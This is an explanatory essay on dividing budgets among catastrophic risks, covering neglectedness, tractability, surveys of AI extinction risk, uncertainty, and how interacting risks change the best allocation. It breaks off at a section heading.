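R and x also depend on how someone defines the problem. Suppose a town expects one death a year from floods and spends $1 million a year on a sea wall. The council then renames the programme "coastal safety" and counts the 1,000 deaths a year expected along the whole coast, where nobody else spends anything. R / x rises a thousandfold, although the money still pays for the same wall. The true value of t falls a thousandfold, because the wall protects only the town. An assessor who believed that tractability never varies by more than a factor of 100 would allow for at most a hundredfold fall, and would conclude that the renamed programme was at least ten times as good as before.

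Defining a problem narrowly can also mislead. Suppose charities spend heavily on poverty in a country but haven't yet reached one particular family. If that family's poverty is counted as a separate problem, it receives no money, so its R / x is infinite, even though helping the family does no more good than helping the one next door. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, as malaria does against global health. The higher score is fair if a donor can fund malaria work alone, but it is misleading if malaria is compared with a broad field whose best parts would also score well separately.

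A more common mistake is to define the problem broadly when estimating the harm and narrowly when adding up the spending. Someone might count all the damage done by bad government decisions, then count only the money spent by the few organisations that describe their work as "improving institutional decision-making". Schools, courts, newspapers and auditors also improve those decisions, and may already have done much of the easy work.

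### Crowdedness and tractability

The word "neglected" can also mislead because in everyday use it means wrongly ignored. Anyone who calls a risk neglected in that sense has already assumed that it deserves more money. One proposal is to talk about "crowdedness" instead, meaning the amount already going to a problem, and to redefine tractability as the share of the problem that one more dollar solves. The marginal return is then importance times tractability. Crowdedness is no longer part of the formula, and only helps to show where a problem currently is on the return curve.

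Founders Pledge, which advises donors, takes a similar approach. Its researchers treat existing spending as one of many influences on tractability, along with political opposition, economic incentives and the need for people to coordinate. They first compare problems by R / x, then judge whether the other influences are strong enough to reverse the ranking. They abandoned the three-factor formula mainly because anyone who can fill in all three factors must already know what another $1 million would achieve, and could have estimated that directly.

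Supporters of the original formula reply that the separate factors are sometimes easier to estimate. Someone may have a rough idea of what twice as many AI safety researchers would achieve, but no idea what another $1,000 would. Founders Pledge's method also requires people to assess tractability while ignoring what they know about existing spending, which is awkward.

Both methods give the same answer when the estimates are right, so the choice between them depends on what evidence is available. A donor who knows the price of a year's malaria drugs for one child, and how many deaths they prevent, can work out the return without adding up everything the world spends on malaria. Research has no comparable unit price, and imagining a doubling of spending may be the best anyone can do. But starting from R / x can leave a risk ranked too high. In the example above, solar storms would begin with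 a twentyfold lead, and an assessor with only a vague sense that they were "harder" might not reduce their score by the necessary factor of 100.

### Problems that pay off only when solved

A deeper objection is that some work does no good until all of it is finished. A vaccine that fails its last trial protects nobody, and a campaign for a new law achieves little until it has a majority. Suppose two vaccines would each cost $1 billion to develop and each prevent 1,000 deaths a year. Developers have already spent $900 million on the first and $10 million on the second. The second looks 90 times as good by R / x. But a funder could finish the first for $100 million and the second for $990 million, so funding the first would prevent about ten times as many deaths per dollar.

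This objection matters most when people know roughly how much work remains. When nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the cost, Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic expected returns applies. In such cases, 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. That is reasonable for open-ended research, but it doesn't help a funder who ignores a nearly finished vaccine because the field looks crowded.

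MacAskill and colleagues suggest replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which compares the return on the next dollar with the average return over the whole cost of solving the problem. The last $100 million for the first vaccine does ten times as much good per dollar as the average over the full $1 billion, so its leverage is 10, even though the first vaccine is less neglected than the second. With constant returns, leverage is always 1, however much people have spent. Leverage therefore works for return curves on which neglectedness misleads. But calculating it requires both the total cost of a solution and the return on the next dollar, and a funder who knew the return on the next dollar wouldn't need the formula.

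### What other funders' choices reveal

So far, existing spending has been a fact about the past that happens to affect the next dollar. It may also contain information, because the people who chose it may have known something about the opportunities. Suppose all funders understand the return curves, care about the same harms and put each dollar where it does the most good. R t / x is then equal to the same number, m, for every funded risk, which means that

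R / x = m / t

If the next dollar did equal good on every funded risk, a risk with 100 times as much expected loss per dollar of current spending as another would have to be 100 times less tractable. A funder who always chose the most neglected risk would then be choosing the worst opportunities, because even the first dollar spent on an unfunded risk would do less good than the next dollar spent on a funded one.

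No one thinks funders are that well informed, but the argument still has some force if they are partly right. Suppose R / x is 100 times as high for one risk as for another, and differences in tractability that other funders have noticed explain a factor of ten. The next dollar then does ten times as much good on the neglected risk, rather than 100 times as much. A new funder who sees no difference in tractability should still allow for one, since experienced funders may have examined the field and found nothing worth funding.

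80,000 Hours accepts that low spending is a good sign only if other people have bad reasons for it. It thinks they often do, because society is far from efficient at doing good. One reason is that funders have different values. If other funders divide their money well by their own values, and a donor cares ten times as much as they do about people in future centuries, she should expect money spent on those people to do about ten times as much good, by her values, as money spent elsewhere. The evidence from the EPA and Friedman's survey also suggests that budgets depend on much besides the harm that money could prevent.

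The comparison with well-informed investors is weaker still for global public goods, meaning benefits that every country enjoys whether or not it has paid for them. Suppose a catastrophe would do equal harm in ten countries, and each government counts only the harm to its own people. Each government then counts only a tenth of the benefit from any dollar it spends. On a logarithmic curve, once the ten governments together have spent a tenth of the best amount for the world, none of them gains by adding more. Even if they were all perfectly informed about the danger, R / x would be ten times as high as for an equally tractable national risk, such as floods on a river that lies within one country. Spending would be low because each government ignores the benefit to other countries, so the low level would not be evidence about whether the money works.

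This is a good reply to someone who infers from small budgets that global catastrophes must be intractable, but it is less useful for comparing one global catastrophe with another. If governments discount every global benefit by the same factor of ten, the discount cancels out, and a difference in spending between two such risks could still reflect a difference in tractability. Asteroids large enough to end civilisation and dangerous AI both threaten every country, so a critic who thinks AI gets too little money relative to asteroids needs a further explanation for that shortfall, such as the newness of the danger or the influence of companies that profit from the technology.

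The argument from other funders also assumes that somebody has evaluated the cause. A cheap share on a stock exchange is probably cheap for a reason, because thousands of investors could have made money by spotting a mistake. But a cause may have no funding because nobody has studied it, and charities don't usually publish the causes they considered and rejected. GiveWell has disclosed some charities it rejected, which helps later donors tell an unexplored field from one that a careful evaluator turned down.

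### Money that the totals miss or miscount

Work done for other reasons often reduces a risk too, so a funder needs to include it in the total spending on that risk. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which contributes to almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes study its causes directly, but general medical research is much larger and has probably produced most of the progress.

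Suppose people spend $10 million directly on a risk of 1,000 deaths a year, and another $990 million on other work that happens to reduce it just as effectively. If t is 0.1 for the whole $1 billion, another $1 million prevents a tenth of a death. An assessor who counts only the $10 million but keeps t at 0.1 expects the same $1 million to prevent ten deaths. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct spending and compensates by lowering the tractability score. This works if the correction is large enough. In this example t has to fall to 0.001, because a 1% increase in direct spending is only a 0.01% increase in all the useful work.

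Spending totals can also overstate how much is being done about a problem, because some of the spending may cancel out. Some climate campaigners promote nuclear power and others oppose it, and the total for climate change includes both groups' budgets. Doubling both budgets might achieve nothing, but it would make the problem look less neglected. A field may also have large grants but few people able to use them, in which case another researcher would be valuable but another dollar would go unspent.

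Annual budgets do not show how long a field has been funded. Two research fields might each get $10 million this year, although one has received that much every year for 50 years and the other has just begun. The older field has spent 50 times as much in total, and its researchers have had far longer to solve the easy problems. Annual budgets also leave out future spending. If governments are about to spend billions on a danger, they may soon pay for work that a donor is considering funding today, and 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to allow for this.

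Very low total spending may even count against a cause. *A cause can be too neglected* describes how its author once considered it an advantage that almost nobody worked on the welfare of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes, but later noticed the drawbacks. The first organisation in such a field has no research to build on, no experienced staff to hire and few supporters, whereas a donor to suicide hotlines can fund people who already know how to run them.

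The right choice can therefore depend on how much a funder has to give. Suppose a new field needs $20 million for training and basic research before it can prevent any deaths, and that each further $1 million prevents three deaths, up to a total of $50 million. An established field prevents one death per $1 million. A funder with $50 million would prevent 90 deaths in the new field and 50 in the established one. A funder with $5 million would prevent five deaths in the established field and none in the new one, unless others later supplied the rest. R / x is the same for both funders, so it doesn't reflect this difference. Still, *A cause can be too neglected* treats set-up costs as only a minor argument against new causes, because spending the first few million may reveal whether a field is worth funding.

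## When the estimates themselves are in doubt

Every calculation so far has started from an estimate of the risk. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting them, but researchers have nothing to count for AI. They ask people for their judgment instead, and the answers differ enormously. A government that distrusts these estimates has to decide whether its doubt is a reason to spend less, and whether to pay for better estimates first.

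### Counting asteroids and polling experts

*How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) explains that astronomers estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth by multiplying the impact rate of a typical near-Earth asteroid by the estimated number of these asteroids. Different teams get similar results. *NEOMOD 3* (2024) estimates that an asteroid more than a kilometre across hits every 570,000 to 660,000 years, compared with about every 750,000 years in an earlier study. Switching from one estimate to the other would change a proportional budget by about a third at most.

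When astronomers disagree more, they can usually find out why. *Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) calculates that bodies like the asteroid Apophis have a close encounter with the Earth every 4,620 years, while an earlier paper estimated every 7,500 years. It attributes the difference to details such as a 10% gap in the assumed number of asteroids and a different treatment of the Earth's gravity. Craters provide a separate check, but the rate at which large ones form is uncertain by about 50%. *Using Gamma Functions in the Mathematical Formulation* (2023) takes this rate from a 1994 study.

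Nobody can check an estimate for AI in this way. Jones's figures are based on a 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that respondents to one version were asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees a similar question. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the wording as "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?", which doesn't mention AI.

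Two other recent studies asked about less extreme events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked them about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds, and let them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy.

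| Who answered | What they estimated | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, no cause specified | Median 25%, mean 34%; middle half from 14% to 50%, full range from 5% to 95% |
| AI experts on the institute's panel, May and June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
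| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, by late 2030 | Mean 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) |

These numbers can't go into the same formula without adjustment. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the last row but not in the others. Even people who answered the same question understood it differently. One of the safety leaders put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

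The answers also depend on who is asked. The summit's attendees had mostly chosen to work on these dangers. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average answer of about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave extinction a greater than 10% chance within a decade, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave it 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

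Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that when a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with the above, since someone can believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The survey measured what worries researchers most, so its results can't serve as a probability for setting a budget.

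Forecasters disagreed widely in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, in which 169 people spent months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds. Some were experts and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* gives the median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 as 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A commenter on the safety leaders' survey says that, even without the seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of individual answers ran from about one in a million to 37%.

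The ranking of risks in the tournament depended on how many deaths were being forecast. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. A proportional budget would therefore favour nuclear war if it were based on the risk of killing a tenth of humanity, and AI if it were based on the risk of extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters later gave nuclear war the largest share of an imaginary $50 billion in a world with no existing spending. They apparently distinguished between how much to spend on a risk in total and where more money would help.

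### Why a wide spread is no reason to spend less

Suppose a government thinks the risk from AI is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%, which averages to about 5%. If the government wants to prevent as much expected harm as possible, it should spend as much as it would if it knew the risk was 5%. A programme that removes a hundredth of the risk lowers it by 0.1 percentage points if the risk is 10%, and by almost nothing if it is 0.01%. The average reduction is about 0.05 points, the same as if the risk were known to be 5%.

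The low figure hardly affects the average, which would still be about 5% if that figure were 0.0001% instead of 0.01%. The average depends mainly on how likely the high figure is to be right. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A government that trusts both groups equally should use about 10%, while one that gives the concerned group only a one in ten chance of being right should use about 2%. If the sceptics' figure were a tenth as high, neither average would fall by more than 0.1 percentage points.

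For the same reason, the mean of a survey can be far above the median, as it was among AI researchers in 2023. A proportional budget based on that mean would be three times as large as one based on the median. The mean is the right figure if each respondent is equally likely to be correct, but that is a strong assumption. Suppose nine people answer 0.1% and a tenth answers 50%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is 5.1%. Even 5.1% may be too low if the tenth person has seen evidence that the others haven't, but 0.1% is about right if that person misread the question. Careless answers don't cancel out, because someone can overstate a 0.1% risk by 50 percentage points but can't understate it by more than 0.1.

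### When the most dangerous cases are the hardest to fix

Using the average risk works only if the share of the risk that money can remove doesn't depend on the size of the risk. Suppose AI is equally likely to pose a 20% risk, of which a programme can remove 1%, or a 1% risk, of which it can remove 20%. The programme lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points in either case. But the average risk and the average share removed are both 10.5%, and multiplying them gives 1.1 points, more than five times the true figure.

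In general, if R is the risk, s is the share of it that the programme removes, and E means the average over all the possibilities,

E[R s] = E[R] E[s] + Cov(R, s)

The last term is the covariance, which is negative when a larger risk tends to go with a smaller removable share. In the example it is −0.9 points. It would be positive if AI were dangerous mainly because companies were neglecting simple precautions, since the risk would then be large and easy to reduce. If the risk were equally likely to be 20%, with 20% of it removable, or 1%, with 1% of it removable, the programme would remove 2 points on average. Multiplying the average risk by the average removable share would understate that reduction by almost half.

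For AI, a negative covariance seems more likely. If making AI systems safe is easy, companies will probably do most of the safety work for their own reasons, leaving a small risk. If it is very hard, the risk will be large and a given amount of research will achieve little. The speed of AI progress could have a similar effect. The institute's panellists thought that rapid progress raises the risk partly because it gives society less time to adapt, and it would also give safety researchers less time. Suppose slow and rapid progress are equally likely, and the risk is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, which are the panel's medians. If a programme could remove 10% of the risk under slow progress but only 2% under rapid progress, it would reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points in either case. Multiplying the average risk (6%) by the average share removed (6%) would give 0.36 points.

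There is little direct evidence on this. The 272 experts estimated each risk twice, first assuming that current practices continue and then assuming that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers. The larger risks fell most, perhaps because they are easier to reduce or because they had further to fall. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that its design can't separate the two explanations. The study also compares different risks, whereas the covariance depends on different possibilities for the same risk. A better test would use the study's public data to check whether the experts who considered a risk unusually large also expected these efforts to remove a smaller share of it.

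A funder who is unsure how large a risk is can estimate a programme's benefit separately for each possible level of risk and average only at the end. This can reverse a choice based on the average share of the risk each programme removes. Suppose one programme removes 20% of a 1% risk but does nothing if the risk is 20%, while another removes 2% of a 20% risk but does nothing if the risk is 1%. If the two risk levels are equally likely, the second programme does twice as much good on average, even though the first removes ten times as large a share of the risk.

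### Proportional budgets as a default

Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. There is a good argument for this when a funder can't tell which risks are more tractable. With logarithmic returns, budgets should be proportional to R t. Such a funder should use the same average t for every risk, which makes the best budgets proportional to R.

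If a funder has no information about tractability and thinks any of the risks could be the easy one, following the marginal rule means spending in proportion to risk. The funder doesn't have to believe that all the risks are equally tractable. Proportional spending also has an advantage over dividing the money equally. If someone splits "AI" into 24 separate risks, an equal division gives AI 24 shares instead of one, but a proportional division gives it the same total as before, provided nobody counts the same harm twice.

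This is the best defence of the proportional rule, but it holds only under narrow conditions. It depends on logarithmic returns; with exponential decay, the same ignorance would lead to "worst first". It also requires tractability to be unrelated to the size of the risk, and AI may well be an exception. Most importantly, funders usually know something about tractability. Anyone who has read about a tested method or a failed programme has a reason to expect more from spending on one risk than on another, and should adjust the shares to match.

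### Budgets that follow mistakes

A proportional budget gives the most extra money to the risks that people overestimate most. Suppose ten hazards each have a t of 0.1 and cause 10 expected deaths a year, and the government has $1 billion to spend. Its estimates are right for eight of them, ten times too high for one and ten times too low for another. The overestimated hazard gets $552 million and the underestimated one gets $5.5 million. On a logarithmic curve, this division prevents 40 deaths a year, while dividing the money equally would prevent 46.

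The marginal rule has the same problem, because its estimates of tractability can be wrong too. Decision analysts call a related effect the optimizer's curse: the option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. The usual remedy is to move every estimate part of the way towards a typical value, with less reliable estimates moving further. In the example, if the government moved its estimates of 100 deaths and 1 death halfway to 10 on a logarithmic scale, to 32 and 3.2, it would prevent nearly 45 deaths a year.

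The correction should be small for large asteroids, where independent methods roughly agree, and larger for a figure that comes from one survey of worried people. But it isn't clear what a typical value would be for AI, since there is no set of similar technologies whose extinction rates anyone could average. The correction also raises estimates that are too low, so a superforecaster's one in a million may need adjusting, just as a safety leader's 95% may.

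### Paying to find out

The funder could pay for better information instead of relying on a default. Suppose two risks each cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, and one has a t of 0.1 and the other 0.01, but nobody knows which is which. With $100 million and logarithmic returns, the best the funder can do is split the money equally and prevent about 430 deaths a year. If the funder knew which risk was more tractable, it would give that one $91 million and prevent about 473.

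A study that revealed the answer would therefore be worth up to $32 million, almost a third of the budget. If it cost that much, the remaining $68 million would do as much good as the full $100 million divided without the study. A study with an 80% chance of identifying the right risk would be worth about $12 million. A study whose result couldn't change the division would be worth nothing. For example, if there were only $1 billion of useful safety projects and the government would fund all of them at any risk above 1%, it would gain nothing by learning whether the risk was 5% or 20%.

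More polling might not settle how large the AI risk is. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts from the 2022 tournament on the 38 of its 172 questions that now have known answers. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four tests of AI ability, while experts had given 24.6%. The experts' better result on AI doesn't give much reason to trust them more on extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and there was almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their views on long-run risk. The next large set of questions won't resolve until 2030.

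Better ways of asking for estimates might help a little. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that few people have deep knowledge of both AI development and a field such as biology, and many wanted to test whether language models could stand in for them. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the question from the survey of researchers to 241 models. Their agreement on a figure of about 10% is very weak evidence because, as Kauk points out, the answers probably reflect published polls and the choices developers made in training.

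Research into what reduces the risk is likely to be a better use of money than a poll about how large the risk is. A funder can test a safety technique on existing systems and learn something within months, and a result that doubles the estimate of tractability changes the budget as much as one that doubles the estimate of risk. Such research may also reduce the risk directly, which a poll can't do. The main argument against studying first is that if the danger might arrive within a decade, five years of studies could leave too little time to use the answers. A government would therefore do better to fund the most promising work while it learns.

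### Should speculative probabilities count at all?

Some people would set the AI figures aside. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and invented numbers have misled people before. According to a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

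However, a government that disregards a probability estimate still has to choose a budget. If it spends nothing, it is acting as though the risk were zero or nothing could be done about it, and it has no better evidence for either belief than the forecasters have for 5%. It can reasonably discount a weak estimate, but only once. The government that gave even odds to 10% and 0.01% had already discounted the higher figure when it arrived at 5%, so reducing the 5% again because it is speculative would count the same doubt twice.

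Another proposal is to ignore any probability below some threshold. That would be a poor way to deal with speculation, because some tiny probabilities are well measured and some large ones are speculative. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year would rule out spending on kilometre-wide asteroids, though the evidence for that risk is among the best for any catastrophe, and would still allow spending on AI risk. Whether a risk met the threshold would also depend on the time span, since odds of 1 in 700,000 a year are about 1 in 7,000 over a century.

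The sceptics have a stronger case when a number is only an upper limit. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group argued from the survival of stars that the chance was below 1 in 50 million over the machine's ten-year life. Kent calculated that this still allowed for up to 120 expected deaths, and thought it was wrong to call such a limit reassuring on its own. But he also stressed that a limit is not an estimate. The survival of stars shows only that the risk is no higher than that, and there were strong theoretical reasons to think it was far lower. Setting a budget in proportion to 120 deaths would mean treating the upper limit as the likely risk.

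Invented dangers are a bigger problem for the proportional rule than for the marginal one. The proportional rule gives a share of the budget to anyone who can describe a way for the world to end and persuade officials to assign it even a small probability. The marginal rule also requires them to explain what the money would do, which is hard for a danger that nobody understands. Some AI safety proposals would fail that test. Others, such as checking whether a model deceives its users, address faults that researchers can observe now, so a funder can judge them without first settling whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20%.

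## Risks that interact and risks that arrive at different times

The benefit of reducing one extinction risk depends on the chance of surviving the others. Preventing an asteroid impact in 2060 does no good if a pandemic wipes out humanity in 2050. The earthquake fault and the chemical plant don't interact in this way, since making one safe saves the same number of people whatever happens at the other. A government can work out the benefit of each of those projects separately and add the two.

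### Surviving every risk at once

If several existential risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving, which makes the chance of surviving both 1.6%. Raising the first chance from 4% to 9% increases the chance of surviving both to 3.6%, while raising the second from 40% to 80% increases it to only 3.2%. The first change helps more, even though it removes 5 percentage points of risk and the second removes 40, because it more than doubles the chance it applies to, while the second only doubles it.

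In their model, s is the chance of surviving a risk with no further spending, a is the amount by which that chance would rise if the risk got the whole budget, and v is the share of the budget it actually gets. The aim is to make this product as large as possible:

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × …

The first dollar should go to the risk with the lowest ratio of s to a, meaning one that humanity is unlikely to survive and that money readily reduces. Spending on that risk raises the chance of surviving it, and therefore its ratio. Once its ratio reaches the next-lowest ratio, both risks should get money.

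Suppose each project in the example costs $100 million, a fraction of the money buys the same fraction of the gain, and the government has $100 million in total. The ratios are 0.8 for the first risk (4 divided by 5) and 1 for the second (40 divided by 40). The first $20 million should go to the first risk, which raises its ratio to 1, and the government should split the other $80 million equally. With $60 million spent on the first risk and $40 million on the second, the survival chances are 7% and 56%, and the chance of surviving both is 3.9%. This is higher than with either project alone, even though the returns on each risk don't diminish. If the government only wanted to remove the most percentage points of risk in total, it would spend everything on the second risk.

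### How people divide the money

Elga and his co-authors tested whether people see this. They asked Americans recruited online to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk, and to divide $100 million among three independent risks to minimise the chance that any of the disasters would happen. For each risk, people saw the chance of disaster and how far spending the whole budget on it would lower that chance. Each person solved six problems from a set of 120. After excluding everyone who failed a check question, the researchers had 783 people in the first experiment and 1,289 in two variations on it.

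People spread the money more evenly than was best. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when three risks get equal shares. The best divisions averaged 0.83, and people's divisions averaged 1.03. This comparison probably exaggerates how evenly people spread the money, because it seems to use the average answer to each problem. If half the participants gave everything to one risk and half gave everything to another, the average would be an even split that nobody chose.

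Averaging is less likely to explain the other main result. In a simple model fitted to the answers, people gave about 80% of the correct weight to how far money would reduce a risk, but only about 27% to the chance of surviving it. Averaging different answers should weaken both effects, not mainly the second.

Changing the wording didn't help. One variation described the money as raising the chance of survival instead of lowering the chance of disaster. The other also showed the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each survival chance. That is the comparison that matters, but it seems to have confused people. About 59% of them failed the check question, compared with about a third in the other versions, and those who passed still divided the money in much the same way. Elga and colleagues suggest showing officials several complete budgets, each labelled with the overall chance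 of catastrophe, so that officials don't have to combine the risks in their heads. They have not tested this, and they would like to repeat the experiment with policymakers.

The participants' habit of spreading money around may serve them better outside the experiment. Returns were constant in these problems, but they usually diminish, which gives a funder another reason to divide the money.

A different experiment, *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, used smaller risks, one at a time. Participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which cost them everything they had earned and ended the game. In any round they could pay a small fixed sum to halve the risk, and pay it again to halve the risk again. They spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones, and went extinct more often than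 they would have with the best strategy. A 10% risk needs two more payments than a 2.5% risk to reach the same level, so spending similar amounts on both leaves the larger risk much too high.

### When each risk is small

Commenting on an online summary of Elga's study, Vasco Grilo objected that the study's problems assume far higher risks than humanity really faces. In the paper's example, the three disasters have chances of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves humanity less than a 0.1% chance of surviving them all. Grilo thinks the real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term is close to 100%. If no risk is above about 10%, the total reduction in risk very nearly equals the sum of the separate reductions, and a funder can go back to comparing the percentage points that each dollar removes.

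Elga agreed that the effect is modest for risks of this size and calculated how large it is. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the first chance raises the overall chance of survival by 10% more than an equal improvement in the second. If the first chance is 80%, the difference is about 24%.

By the same calculation, this effect is small for most estimates of the risk from AI. If AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, the median answer in the 2023 survey of researchers, removing a percentage point of AI risk is worth about 5% more than removing a point of asteroid risk. Uncertainty about what the money would achieve is far larger than that. The effect becomes important only at very high estimates. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 95% should value removing a point of AI risk about 20 times as highly as removing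 a point of asteroid risk, because humanity would probably not be around to benefit from the asteroid programme.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Reducing one extinction risk makes it more worthwhile to reduce another, because humanity, if it avoids the second, is then less likely to be destroyed by the first. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) find the opposite for disasters that leave people alive but poorer.

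In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen in the future, and each will halve consumption (what people buy and use). A society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption, both now and in the future. Well-being is −1 divided by consumption as a fraction of its present level, so a given loss hurts more when people are already poor. If both disasters happen, future consumption falls to a quarter of its present level and well-being is −4. Before subtracting the 35%, averting one disaster raises consumption to a half and well-being to −2. Averting the other as well raises well-being to −1, which is half as large a gain as the first.

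People would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to avert either disaster if the other were still to come. Each project costs only 35%, so each passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Once the society has averted one disaster, people would give up only 33% of their consumption to avert the other, so the second project fails. Total present and future well-being, minus the costs, is highest if the society averts only one disaster, at −4.62, compared with −4.73 if it averts both and −5 if it averts neither.

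The general rule requires both sides of the test in terms of well-being. If w is the share of consumption that people would give up to avert a disaster and τ is the share that averting it actually costs, then

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Here η measures how strongly people mind a fall in consumption, and the example uses an η of 2. The best set of disasters to avert is the one with the highest value of

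(1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / [(1 + K₁)(1 + K₂) …]

The benefits add and the costs multiply. A society that is definitely going to avert the first disaster should avert the second only if

B₂ / K₂ > 1 + B₁

In the example, B is 0.67 and K is 0.54 for both disasters. The ratio of B to K is 1.24, which would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test but falls short of the 1.67 required for the second project. That requirement rises with the benefit of the first project.

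Choosing the best project first and then adding the next best can still miss the best combination. Martin and Pindyck consider three disasters. Averting the first is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while averting either of the others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. A society that could avert only one should choose the first, for a score of 1.33 on the formula above. Adding one of the others raises the score to 1.39, and adding the third lowers it to 1.37, so a planner who went step by step would stop at two. But averting the second and third without the first scores 1.41, and the planner's first choice rules out that combination.

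The same thing can happen with many small projects. If averting each of a large number of disasters is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, the society should avert only 17 of them when η is 2, and only six when η is 4.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real dangers: a pandemic virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. On their figures, each is worth averting on its own. With η at 2, the best set to avert leaves out climate change and earthquakes. With η at 4, it includes climate change but leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes, because people who mind poverty more give extra weight to rare and very severe losses. Martin and Pindyck call the numbers rough, and those for terrorism rest on a few authors' subjective estimates, so the lists aren't a guide to policy. The lists do show that a project can drop out of the best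 set even if its own costs and the danger it prevents stay the same.

These results also hold when a society can choose how much to reduce each danger instead of having to avert it completely. The other dangers still make the test harder for any one danger to pass. The best way for the society to spread its effort depends on the cost of each further reduction. If the first reductions are almost free and the last ones are prohibitively expensive, it should spend some money on every danger. If the cost stays roughly constant, the best plan is usually to eliminate some dangers, ignore others and partly reduce at most one.

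The ordinary test still gives the right answer for each project if η is 1, which makes well-being logarithmic in consumption. It is also nearly right when all the projects together are small compared with the economy. For example, a programme that cuts the risk from AI from 5% to 4.9% leaves the case for asteroid defence almost unchanged. The interaction would matter for budgets like the 15.8% of GDP in Jones's baseline, if the spending worked as intended.

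Disasters that kill people can interact in the same way, provided most people survive. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) study pandemics that kill part of the population without making the survivors poorer, using the value of a statistical life to convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. They estimate that people would give up more than 10% of consumption every year to avoid such pandemics, and that this figure would be a good deal lower without the separate danger of economic disasters. Each danger makes it more valuable to avert the other. One danger can therefore raise or lower the value of averting another, depending on whether anyone would survive them, and a budget proportional to risk accounts for neither effect.

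### Why a ranked list can waste money

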